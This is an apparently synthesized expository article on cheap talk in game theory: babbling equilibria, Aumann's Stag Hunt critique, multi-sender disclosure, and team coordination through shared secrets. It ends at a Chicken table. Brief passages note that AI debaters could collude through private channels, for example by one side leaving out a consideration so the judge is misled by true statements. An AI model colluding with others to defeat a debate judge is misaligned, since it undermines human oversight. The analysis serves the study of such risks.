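# Cheap talk and private communication in multi-party debate: what game theory predicts and how AI participants behave

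## Cheap talk, private channels and the forms of debate

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Examples include friends settling where to eat, a committee member promising her vote, and a sales manager telling a rival that prices ought to go up. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Since the 1980s, game theorists have worked out when cheap talk should change behaviour and when a sensible listener will ignore it.

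The simplest models of cheap talk have two parties and one channel between them. Debates usually have more parties and more channels. Several people may argue in front of a judge, or a committee may talk before it votes, and some participants may also confer privately. Language models now take part in such exchanges as debaters, negotiators and panel members. The same questions arise for them, but their operator can also instruct some of them to coordinate, a problem that human groups seldom face so directly.

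### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that rank outcomes by how much the player wants them, whether the player cares about money, winning an argument, or a stranger's welfare. A strategy is a plan for what the player will do in every situation where they might have to choose.

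A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many actions has at least one if players may randomise. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on the game theorists Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling treats this proof as the starting point for their work. But many games have several equilibria, and the definition does not explain how players come to expect the same one. The obvious way is for them to talk. Van Damme (1994), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has a reason to deviate when someone recommends it to all of them. Game theorists have disagreed about whether players will follow a recommendation that passes this test.

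Adding talk to a game gives players more strategies. In the model from *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), each player either sends a cooperative signal or stays silent. Both then play a donation game, in which a player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. A strategy specifies whether to signal, whether to cooperate if the other player signals, and whether to cooperate if the other player stays silent. There are eight such strategies, including signalling cooperation and then defecting whether or not the other player signalled.

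### What makes talk cheap

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell had used the same three words in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987).

Costless means that sending the message does not itself change anyone's payoff. Saying "I am able" takes a second, but a university degree takes years to get and may persuade an employer for that reason. Nonbinding means that no contract or penalty stops the speaker from acting otherwise. Nonverifiable means that nobody can establish whether the message is true, so a debater who produces the document she is talking about is no longer engaging in cheap talk.

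Cheap talk can still affect payoffs by changing what listeners do. In Farrell and Rabin's first example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, while a company, Rayco, thinks the two equally likely. Rayco can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If her ability is high and she gets the demanding job, she receives 2 and Rayco receives 1. If her ability is low and she gets the undemanding job, she receives 1 and Rayco receives 3. A mismatch gives both of them nothing. Sally therefore has no reason to lie, and in one equilibrium she tells the truth and Rayco acts on it.

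The same game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and everyone ignores them. Rayco gives Sally the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco if the odds on her ability are even, compared with 0.5 for the demanding job. Sally has no reason to base her messages on her ability, because they don't affect Rayco's decision. Rayco is right to ignore messages that are unrelated to her ability.

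The argument does not depend on anything specific to Sally. Players can keep playing any equilibrium of a game without talk after a stage of free messages is added, as long as every speaker picks messages at random and every listener ignores them. Nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so a babbling equilibrium always exists. Adding cheap talk therefore never removes an outcome that was an equilibrium without it.

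That makes prediction difficult. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd in a case like Sally's, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. In their view, communication can fail because of bad incentives but not because of incomprehension. They defend this assumption about the players largely by introspection. They also don't assume that talk conveys everything that incentives permit. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she would earn more as a manager who keeps that knowledge to herself than as an employee who has already revealed it. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals it before Rayco hires her, but only if Rayco interprets "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks.

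### Who can hear, and when

On an open channel, every participant sees every message. Only some participants can read a private channel, which is disclosed if the others know it exists and secret if they do not.

Whether a private channel is disclosed or secret affects how outsiders can respond to it. A committee member who sees two colleagues step into the corridor cannot hear them, but she can allow for the chance that they will return with an agreement. She cannot do so if she has no idea that they talk. Secrecy also makes the concept of equilibrium harder to apply, because the standard analysis supposes that all players know which game they are in, and an outsider to a secret channel responds sensibly to the wrong game. A theorist can address this by letting outsiders assign some probability to a hidden channel, but the results then depend on that probability.

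Privacy can favour either lying or candour. A speaker with two listeners may be believable in public but not in private, because she wants one listener to believe what she least wants the other to believe. *Lobbying with two audiences* compares public and private statements that the speaker can certify. Certification makes it possible for her to reveal everything in private but not in public, and rules out the reverse. The comparison between public and private statements therefore depends on the third condition in the definition of cheap talk.

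The timing of talk also matters. Before play, nobody has acted yet, so listeners can judge a message only by the speaker's incentives. During play, talk alternates with action, so players can accuse each other, excuse themselves and renegotiate in response to what others have done. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two competing firms proposes partway through play that both cut output.

### Three forms of debate

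Multi-party debates differ above all in who acts when the talking stops.

In some debates a judge alone decides the outcome, as when lawyers argue in court or two language models defend opposite answers in front of a person. The debaters care about the verdict and can influence it only by what they say. A report of something only the debater has seen is cheap talk in the strict sense, but an argument that the judge can check line by line is not, because it is verifiable.

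In a committee or jury, members discuss and then vote. Every speaker is also a listener who votes, and the voting rule determines how much one member's change of mind can affect the outcome.

In other settings, nobody decides for the group. The players talk and then each chooses its own action, as when firms set prices or states decide whether to arm. A promise matters only through its effect on what the others do.

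Through a private channel, two debaters can agree on what to keep from the judge, committee members can form a bloc, and independent players can plan a joint move against the rest. Real proceedings often mix these forms, but the effect of talk is easiest to isolate when players talk and then act, as they do in all the standard small games.

### Where talk changes nothing

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. A penalty kick is an example. The kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right. If the sides match, the goalkeeper gains 1 and the kicker loses 1; otherwise the payoffs are reversed. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

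Suppose the kicker announces "left". If the keeper believed him and dived left, the kicker would do better to shoot right, so the keeper should not believe the announcement. Whatever has been said, each player can secure an average payoff of 0 by choosing a side at random. In equilibrium neither accepts less than that, and because the payoffs sum to zero, neither can get more, so the announcement doesn't change either player's average payoff. The same proof applies to every two-player zero-sum game, with the value of that game in place of 0.

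It assumes that both sides reason correctly. If the keeper is gullible, the kicker should lie to him. It also assumes that there are only two players. Among three, the payoffs may sum to zero while two players still share an interest in gaining at the third's expense, and talk between those two can then matter a great deal. Pure opposition is also rare. According to the Nobel Prize paper, Schelling turned attention from games like chess to the mixture of conflict and common interest in almost every decision that involves several people.

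The Prisoner's Dilemma has such a mixture, but talk still fails when the game is played only once. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort. Each cell gives Susan's payoff first, then Roberto's.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

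Low effort gives Susan a higher payoff whatever Roberto does. She gets 8 rather than 7 if he chooses high effort, and 6 rather than 5 if he chooses low effort. Roberto is in the same position, so they end up with 6 each when they could have had 7. Suppose Susan promises high effort. Her promise is self-committing if she would want to keep it when Roberto believes her. It is not, because she would still prefer low effort. Roberto would also prefer low effort, even if he were certain that she would keep her word.

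Talking does sometimes lead real people to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin remark that when the stakes are moderate, people behave as if they preferred to cooperate with a cooperator. If so, the payoff table misstates their payoffs, and they are playing a different game.

### The Stag Hunt and the quarrel over promises

That other game is close to the Stag Hunt. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. In a simple version, the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

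| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **Artemis: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Artemis doesn't know which Calliope will choose. The stag is worth 10 to Artemis if Calliope hunts it too and nothing if she hunts it alone, while the hare is worth 3 either way. She should therefore hunt stag only if she thinks Calliope is at least 30% likely to do the same.

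Suppose Artemis says "I will hunt stag". The message is self-committing because if Calliope believes it, she will hunt stag too, and then Artemis will want to do as she said. Artemis also gains nothing by lying, since hunting hare gives her 3 whatever Calliope does. Calliope therefore seems to have little reason to doubt her, and talk may well move the pair from the worse equilibrium to the better one.

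Farrell argued in the late 1980s that self-commitment is enough to make a stated intention credible. Aumann replied in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) with a different payoff table.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game still has the same two equilibria, and "I will hunt stag" is still self-committing. But a hare hunter now gets 8 if the other player hunts stag and 7 if she hunts hare, perhaps because there is less competition for the hares. So Artemis would send the message and want Calliope to believe it whether or not it is true. The message is therefore not self-signalling, Farrell and Rabin's later term for a stated intention that the speaker wants believed only if it is true. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted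 in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, define the two properties formally. Let $g(a, c)$ be the speaker's payoff when she plays $a$ and the listener plays $c$, and let $b(a)$ be the listener's best response to $a$. An action $a$ is self-committing if $g(a, b(a)) > g(a', b(a))$ for every other action $a'$. The game is self-signalling for the speaker if $g(a, b(a)) > g(a, c)$ for every $a$ and every other reply $c$, which means that whatever she is going to play, she wants the listener to respond correctly. Aumann's table fails this condition when she plays hare, because the correct response gives her 7 and the mistaken one gives her 8. In the simpler table the two payoffs tie at 3, which Baliga and Morris count as passing in their own example.

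The two tables also differ in how risky it is to hunt stag. In Aumann's, Artemis needs to be at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will hunt stag before doing so herself is worth the risk, compared with 3/10 in the earlier table. So if talk works in one game and fails in the other, the cause could be the motive to lie or the greater risk. We can separate the two by subtracting 1 from each hunter's payoff in Aumann's table wherever the other hunts stag. Joint stag then pays 8, and a hare always pays 7. The subtraction lowers the payoffs from both of a hunter's options equally, so her best choice never changes and the threshold is still 7/8, but she no longer has a motive to lie. Baliga and Morris call the subtracted part of the payoff a spillover, the benefit that one player gets from the other's action whatever she does herself.

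The remaining dispute is about what the players believe. If Artemis thinks that Calliope will probably play safe whatever anyone says, with a small chance that she is trusting, Artemis should say "stag" and hunt hare, which is Aumann's case. If Artemis is instead more than 7/8 sure that Calliope will believe her, she should say "stag" and hunt stag, and Calliope is right to join her. Charness regards both views as internally consistent, and the arithmetic supports him. Farrell granted that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses her move before her message, but called matters "rather unclear" if she chooses the message first. The economist John Harsanyi, working with Reinhard Selten, had judged equilibria by both their payoffs and their risk, but Aumann's argument persuaded him to drop the payoff criterion. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of the argument but still suspected that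 talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag.

Later theorists have mostly described the players in more detail. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, assume inexperienced players who think only a limited number of steps ahead about one another. Communication then helps in games of common interest with positive spillovers, provided that each player has more reason to take a higher action when the other does. Aumann's table meets these conditions. They also find games in which two-way communication does harm. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, require an equilibrium that players would not jointly leave for a better one if they could talk again. Hunting hare fails that test in either table, but the test assumes that players who talk can switch together, which Aumann doubted.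 Laboratory evidence is mixed. Charness found that people behaved roughly as Farrell expected when the message came before the choice, while *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* reports results that support Aumann.

Aumann's point is better supported when the listener is unsure what the speaker wants. Baliga and Morris have two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90, and each firm gets a return of 100 if both invest. With probability 1/5, however, firm 1's cost is 110, in which case it will never invest. Without talk neither firm invests, because firm 2 would expect at best 4/5 of 10 minus 1/5 of 90, a loss of 10. Suppose firm 1 can announce its cost, and each firm loses 1 when the other invests. A high-cost firm 1 then doesn't want firm 2 to invest, so it tells the truth, and in one equilibrium both firms invest whenever firm 1's cost is low. If each firm instead gains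 1 when the other invests, a high-cost firm 1 wants firm 2 to invest and would claim a low cost. The claim becomes worthless, and no equilibrium has any investment. Talk can no longer bring about joint investment, even though it has become more attractive to both firms. This result follows from the equilibrium conditions alone, without any appeal to how people ordinarily use language.

All these examples have one speaker. When two people talk at once they can contradict each other, and even a mild conflict of interest then limits what they achieve. The standard example is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each gets 2 at their favourite event, 1 at the other and 0 if they go separately. "I'm going to the opera" and "I'm going to the fight" are each self-committing and self-signalling, but if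 the couple say them at the same time, neither statement settles where they will meet. Farrell showed in 1987 that in games with such payoffs talk brings partial but never complete coordination. If we apply his kind of equilibrium to these payoffs, the couple meet 44 per cent of the time without talk and 62 per cent after one round of simultaneous announcements, and each person's expected payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.93. More rounds help, but slowly and up to a point. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds, each player can count on at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium, which here is 1, the same as they would get by letting the other choose.

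## Talk before a judge: one informed speaker, then several

Unlike the hunters and the couple, who talked about what they were going to do, a speaker before a judge usually talks about facts. She knows something that the judge doesn't, the judge alone decides, and both of them care about the decision. Most later work on such talk builds on a model by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed incorrect statements in the proof of that paper's first theorem in a *Corrigendum*, and the theorem itself stands.

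### How one biased speaker talks

Suppose a city council, the judge, has to choose the height of a flood wall, and only its engineer knows how high the water will rise. The right height is $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and the council initially considers all values equally likely. If it builds to height $y$, its loss is $(y-\theta)^2$. The engineer would like a slightly higher wall, so her loss is $(y-\theta-b)^2$. The council knows her bias, $b$.

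When $b = 1/20$, an engineer who knows that the right height is 0.50 would say 0.55 if the council believed whatever she reported. A council that expected this would subtract 0.05, and she would then add more. She therefore cannot credibly report the exact height, although she can credibly give a rough one.

Say she uses only the words "low", "middle" and "high", each of which covers an interval of heights. When the council hears one of them, its best choice is the midpoint of that interval. At a cut-point between two intervals the engineer has to be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise she would stretch one of them in her favour. Let $t_{i-1}$, $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$ be neighbouring cut-points. At $t_i$ she would like a wall of height $t_i + b$, which must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

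$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

This rearranges to $t_{i+1}-t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$, so each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$, or 0.2 here. Three intervals of length 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the range. Four will not fit, because even if the first had no length, the others would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. The council can therefore hear at most three distinct messages, and there are also equilibria with fewer.

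| Messages | Cut-points | Heights the council builds | Council's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.016 |

A larger bias makes the engineer's messages vaguer. She always leans towards the higher of two neighbouring messages, and she holds back only when it would lead to a wall even higher than she wants. The more biased she is, the further apart the two walls must be to hold her back, so the intervals must be wider. $N$ messages are possible only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$, so three messages need a bias below 1/12 and two need a bias below 1/4. At a bias of 1/4 or more, her messages carry no information, even though she and the council still agree that a high flood calls for a higher wall than a low one.

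The engineer suffers from this too. Her average loss is the council's plus $b^2$, or about 0.018 with three messages. If she could commit to telling the truth, it would be only 0.0025. The council would also do better to let her choose the height herself. The wall would then always be 0.05 too high, and the council's loss would be 0.0025 instead of 0.016.

### Cross-checking two speakers

Suppose the council hires a second engineer, who also knows the right height and wants the wall 0.05 higher than that. The two report at the same time, and the council builds to the lower figure. If the right height is 0.50 and both say so, neither can gain by changing her report. A higher figure has no effect, and a lower one gives her a lower wall, which she likes even less, so both tell the truth. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that an equilibrium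 with full disclosure exists whenever two speakers lean in the same direction, however strongly.

It matters that the engineers report at the same time. If the first says 0.55 and the second hears this, the second has no reason to correct the figure, because she also wants 0.55. Krishna and Morgan (2001) show in *A Model of Expertise* that a judge who consults two biased experts one after the other never gets full disclosure in equilibrium.

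Suppose the second engineer is replaced by an accountant who wants a wall 0.1 lower than the council does, while the first engineer wants one 0.1 higher. Building to the lower figure no longer works, because the accountant would understate. If the engineer says 0.6 and the accountant says 0.5, at least one of them is wrong, and the council can't tell which. If the accountant is right, the engineer has lied, and to deter that lie the council must avoid every height between 0.5 and 0.7, because she would prefer any of them to 0.5. If the engineer is right, the accountant has lied, and the council must avoid every height between 0.4 and 0.6 for the same reason. A wall of 0.4 or 0.7 would deter both lies.

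Each speaker's bias thus rules out a stretch twice as long as the bias. When the two biases add up to more than half the range, for some pairs of reports the two stretches cover the whole range, and the council has no deterrent left. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that full disclosure by two opposed speakers who report at the same time is impossible exactly when their biases exceed that threshold.

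A council that hears 0.5 and 0.6 would build to 0.7 only if it concluded that both advisers are wrong. The definition of equilibrium allows this because honest speakers never disagree, so nothing determines what the council should believe when they do. Battaglini calls such equilibria a theoretical possibility and doesn't defend them. He tests them by giving each speaker a tiny chance of misreading the facts. Honest speakers then sometimes disagree, the council has to attribute this to error, and its estimate shifts smoothly with each report. As a result, at least one speaker gains by shading her report. On a single question, no equilibrium in which both speakers simply tell the truth survives this test, including the one with two like-minded engineers. Disguised forms of full disclosure also fail, though Battaglini proves this only for large biases.

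### Asking about two things

Decisions with more than one part are easier for the judge. Suppose the council must also choose the size of the pumps behind the wall, and the engineer is biased only about the wall and the accountant only about the pumps. The council can ask the accountant about the wall and the engineer about the pumps. Neither has any reason to lie, however large their biases are.

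The method also works when the biases overlap. Suppose the engineer wants both the wall and the pumps one unit larger than the council does (each measured in its own units), and replace the accountant with a contractor who wants only the wall larger. The council takes the figure for the wall from the engineer and the total of the two figures from the contractor. If the engineer overstates the wall by one unit, the total stays the same, so the pumps shrink by one unit. She gets the wall she wants, but the pumps are now two units too small for her, and her loss rises from $1+1=2$ to $0+4=4$. The contractor can change only the pumps by misreporting the total, and he wants the same pumps as the council.

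Battaglini (2002) shows that full disclosure is possible in almost all such cases, however large the conflict of interest. In the standard version, the speakers' biases must not lie along the same line. If they do, the council cannot find two different directions in which to trust them. The full-disclosure equilibrium survives small mistakes because any two answers are compatible, so the council never has to interpret a contradiction.

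Battaglini applies the result to the US Congress. Theories that considered a single question implied that a legislature learns most from committees that share its preferences. But a study he cites found a significant ideological bias in a third of the committees it examined, including those for foreign affairs and the armed services. If the direction of a bias matters more than its size, a legislature can still learn much from a heavily biased committee.

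Ambrus and Takahashi point out that this depends on an unlimited range of possible answers. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military, so she asks the left-wing analyst about military spending and the right-wing analyst about education spending. But the two figures may add up to more than the budget, and healthcare spending cannot be negative. She then needs a response that deters both analysts from misreporting. In this example she can spend everything on healthcare, which neither analyst ever prefers to the right allocation.

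Whether such a response exists depends on the biases and on the shape of the set of possible answers. On a square, one corner deters both speakers as long as they do not lean in opposite directions on either question. On a disc, full disclosure is possible only if the speakers lean in exactly the same direction or if neither bias is longer than the radius. Ambrus and Takahashi add a condition similar to Battaglini's, that reports which nearly agree with the truth should lead to nearly the right decision. On a disc, this condition rules out full disclosure for any two biases in different directions, however small. Unless the two speakers are exactly opposed, the judge usually still learns something from them in equilibrium, however large their biases, whereas a single speaker with a large bias on one question conveys nothing.

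### When the speakers confer first

This cross-checking works only if the speakers act separately. Suppose the two like-minded engineers each want a wall one metre too high, and there is no limit on the possible heights. If both tell the truth, each has a loss of 1. If they meet beforehand and agree to add a metre to their reports, the council, which builds to the lower figure, builds the wall they want, and both losses fall to 0. They don't need a contract, because neither would gain by reporting anything else if she expects the other to keep to the plan. A council that knew they had met would have to treat them as one biased speaker, but if the meeting was secret, it would take their matching reports as confirmation.

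Speakers with opposed interests are harder to draw into a joint lie. Suppose the engineer wants the wall a metre higher and the accountant wants it a metre lower. A joint lie that raises it by $d$ metres changes their losses from 1 each to $(d-1)^2$ for the engineer and $(d+1)^2$ for the accountant. Any $d$ that helps one hurts the other. Their total loss rises from 2 to $2+2d^2$, so even payments between them could not make the lie worthwhile for both. On a single question, a judge who picks speakers with equal and opposite biases therefore has some protection against collusion through a private channel.

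The protection may disappear when there are two questions. Suppose the engineer wants both the wall and the pumps one unit larger, and the accountant wants both one unit smaller. The engineer gives the wall a weight of 10 and the pumps a weight of 1, while the accountant gives the wall 1 and the pumps 10. If the council learns the truth, each has a loss of $10+1=11$. But they could agree to make the council believe that the wall should be one unit larger than it really should be, and the pumps one unit smaller. Each then gets exactly what they want on the question they care about more and is two units away on the other, for a loss of $0+1\times 2^2=4$.

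Whether the engineer and the accountant keep to their deal depends on how the council uses their reports. The council can get the truth from both by letting each report move the decision only in a fixed ratio. The engineer's report takes ten units off the pumps for every unit it adds to the wall. This ratio cancels out her bias, because a small exaggeration gains her nothing and a larger one leaves her worse off. The accountant's report moves the wall by ten units for every unit it moves the pumps. Both have to misreport slightly to bring about the deal. But if the accountant does his part, the engineer can reverse her own lie and cut her loss from 4 to about 0.4, while his rises to about 36. He has the same temptation, so a private promise is not enough to hold them to the deal.

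In his draft, Battaglini calls an equilibrium collusion-proof if the speakers, facing the same judge, have no other equilibrium that is better for one and no worse for the other. The equilibrium with two questions meets this test when losses are quadratic, both questions carry equal weight and the biases do not lie along the same line. The rule of taking the lower figure from like-minded speakers does not. Battaglini warns that the result doesn't hold for every reasonable loss function. The result also covers only agreements that the speakers want to keep. Two speakers who deal with each other repeatedly, or who take orders from the same person, may still be able to trade lies (agreements about actions raise the same difficulty of enforcement).

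### One speaker with two audiences

Privacy also matters when one speaker addresses several people who act on what she says. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, discuss a firm that wants its bond-raters to think profits are high and its union to think they are low. The firm would tell either audience the same thing in private whatever its profits were, so neither should believe it. We can put numbers on the firm's gain from telling each audience the truth rather than misleading it.

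| | Profits are high | Profits are low |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters learn the truth** | 3 | −1 |
| **Union learns the truth** | −1 | 3 |
| **Both learn the truth** | 2 | 2 |

In private, the firm would lie to the raters when profits are low and to the union when profits are high. In public, it must tell both audiences the same thing, and it does better by telling the truth whether profits are low or high. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Discipline can also be one-sided, when the firm would be honest with one audience even in private and its stake there is large enough to keep it honest with both in public.

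Speaking in public can also destroy credibility that a speaker has in private. Suppose the firm would gain 1 by being honest with the raters in either case, but would lose 4 if the union learned of high profits. It can talk honestly to the raters in private, but a public statement would not be credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, citing letters of recommendation and treaty negotiations as examples. In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public, since two gains from honesty add up to a gain. That result depends on there being only two possible facts. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allows three and finds cases in which the speaker can inform the listeners in private but nobody can believe her in public.

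Listeners in this model always do at least as well knowing the truth as not knowing it, but a speaker may prefer to say nothing even when he would be believed. Suppose a boss has two candidates for one promotion, and each will stay if she thinks her chances are about even but leave if she knows she has lost. If he wants to keep both, he should give no hint of which one he will promote.

*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) adds a second listener to Crawford and Sobel's model, which allows partial disclosure. Each listener chooses his own action, and his bias is how much higher he wants that action to be than the speaker does. When the speaker talks to each listener privately, each conversation is as informative as it would be if the other listener didn't exist. In public, with quadratic losses, the speaker talks as if to one listener whose bias is the average of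 the two.

With biases of −1/2 and 1/2, the speaker can tell neither listener anything in private, because both biases exceed the limit of 1/4 in size. Public talk depends on the average bias, which is 0 here, so she can tell them everything in public. With biases of 0 and 1/2, she can be completely open with the first listener in private, but the average is 1/4 and public talk conveys nothing. If the first bias is 0, she does better in public when the second is just above 1/4 and better in private when it is just below 1/2. She can often improve on both by making a rough statement to everyone and then adding detail in private. The public statement commits her to one story, and she can then tell more to a listener who shares more of her interests.

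### Arguments that a judge can check

So far the judge has had only the speakers' words and motives to go on. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second tradition, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose an applicant can show her exam mark or keep it to herself, and the employer knows she has one. The applicant with the top mark will show it. The employer will then take silence to mean a lower mark, so the next best applicant will show hers, and so on down. Everyone but the weakest applicant discloses. With cheap talk, the applicants could convey nothing about their marks, because they all want to look as good as possible.

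This reasoning fails if the employer isn't sure that a mark exists, or if the speaker has more evidence than there is time to hear. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied limited time in *Debates and Decisions* (2001). In their model, five independent considerations each favour side A or side B with equal probability, and the judge wants to choose the side favoured by at least three. Both debaters know all five. A debater can prove any consideration that favours his side but cannot fake one, and the judge can hear only two arguments in total.

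If one debater presents both arguments, the judge does best to sort the considerations into a group of three and a group of two, and to decide for him only if both arguments come from the same group. She then makes the wrong decision in 4 of the 32 possible cases. She does better by hearing one argument from A and then one reply from B, provided that she counts only certain replies.

| A's argument | Replies that win for B |
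|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Now she errs in only three cases. She wrongly decides for A when only considerations 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, favour him, and wrongly decides against him when exactly 1, 3 and 5 do. Although all five considerations matter equally, the rule lets consideration 3 defeat argument 2 but not argument 1. This helps because the judge also learns from a reply what the debater could not say, so she can learn about three considerations from two arguments. If B answers argument 1 with consideration 3, for example, she can infer that consideration 2 favours A, because B would otherwise have used it.

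Speakers can slant even verifiable arguments. In the model of *Strategic Argumentation*, the persuader slants his reports towards the side he prefers without completely suppressing the other side. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that if a speaker with two audiences would disclose all her evidence in private but not in public, she is always better off speaking in public.

A private channel is less useful to debaters who can't lie, but two of them can still use it to agree to leave out a consideration, though not to invent one. Opponents normally have no reason to do this, because whatever harms one side's case helps the other's. Proposals for debate between AI systems rely on the same opposition. But if B has privately agreed to let A win, he only has to answer argument 1 with something other than consideration 2. The judge will then hear only true statements and still draw the wrong conclusion,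 because she won't hear consideration 2.

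## Private agreements within a group

Debaters can use a private channel to mislead a judge, but allies can also use one simply to stop an opponent from predicting their argument. Suppose A and B argue on the same side against C. A and B each pick one of two lines of argument, and C has time to prepare a rebuttal to only one. All three choose at the same time. A and B win if they pick the same line and C has prepared for the other. Otherwise C wins.

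### What a shared secret is worth

If A and B can't talk, each has to choose alone. Let A pick the first line with probability $x$ and B pick it with probability $y$. They win with probability $xy$ if C prepares for the second line, and with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$ if C prepares for the first. C may know $x$ and $y$, so A and B can count only on the smaller of the two probabilities. Their product is $x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y)$. Neither $x(1-x)$ nor $y(1-y)$ can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the smaller probability is at most 1/4. A and B can guarantee 1/4 if each tosses a coin.

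Even if A and B can talk for as long as they like, they still can't guarantee more than 1/4 when C hears and understands everything. If they agree on the first line, C prepares for it, and if they toss a coin together, C hears the result. When the conversation ends, C knows everything A and B have told each other, and any remaining randomness in A's choice is independent of any in B's. The same calculation therefore applies after every possible conversation.

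Suppose instead that A and B toss one coin where C can't see it, and both take the first line on heads and the second on tails. They always match, and C prepares for the wrong line half the time. They can't raise that above half, because C can also choose by tossing a coin. Learning that they tossed a coin doesn't help C unless she also learns the result, so in this game a disclosed private channel is as useful to A and B as a secret one.

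Open talk can still help A and B. Suppose they always take the first line and C always prepares for it. A and B lose every time, but neither can gain by switching alone, because their lines would then differ. This is a Nash equilibrium, and they can escape it by openly agreeing to toss separate coins, which raises their chance of winning from 0 to 1/4. The limit of 1/4 also assumes that C can work out everything that follows from what she hears. But two people can agree on an encryption key in public, as computers do when they connect to a secure website. If C can't break the encryption in time, A and B can communicate privately even though she hears everything they say.

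Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses the same game using three players who turn pennies. He points out that without a shared coin, it matters who has to reveal their odds first. If C had to announce her odds first, A and B would both take the line she was less likely to rebut, and they would win at least half the time. The order doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game. It doesn't matter here either if A and B share a coin, because they then act as a single player.

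A and B also don't need a private channel during the debate. They can agree on a set of plans in advance and, as Farina notes, choose among them using a shared signal such as a clock, by feeding the time into the same random number generator. C can read the clock too, so they have to keep their rule secret. A channel that stays open during the debate can help them more. Suppose A finds out which rebuttal C has prepared. If A can still whisper to B, they are certain to win. Otherwise B keeps to the plan, and they win only half the time. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) shows that in games with many moves, the worst-case loss from a weaker form of coordination grows without limit as the game gets larger.

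Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the general model, in which a team of players with identical payoffs faces one adversary and cannot coordinate its random choices. They proved that the strategies that guarantee the team the highest payoff are part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no other Nash equilibrium gives the team more. Without a shared secret, A and B can therefore get at most 1/4 in any equilibrium of the game.

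Without a shared secret, a larger team can lose far more than half its chances of winning. Suppose there are ten lines, C leaves only one of them without a rebuttal, and three allies must all pick that one. With a shared secret they win one time in 10, and without it one time in 1,000. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that a shared secret multiplies what a team can guarantee by at most $m^{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of players, including the adversary, and $m$ is the number of actions each player has. The example reaches this limit, but the typical gain is much smaller. When they drew payoffs at random, the average gain in large three-player games was at most about 15 per cent. In games modelled on price competition, however, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of possible actions grew. A private channel is most valuable when allies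 must match their choices exactly and the opponent can't foresee the match.

### Recommendations from a mediator

A and B want the same thing, but linked random choices can also help people whose interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
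| **Driver 1: straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

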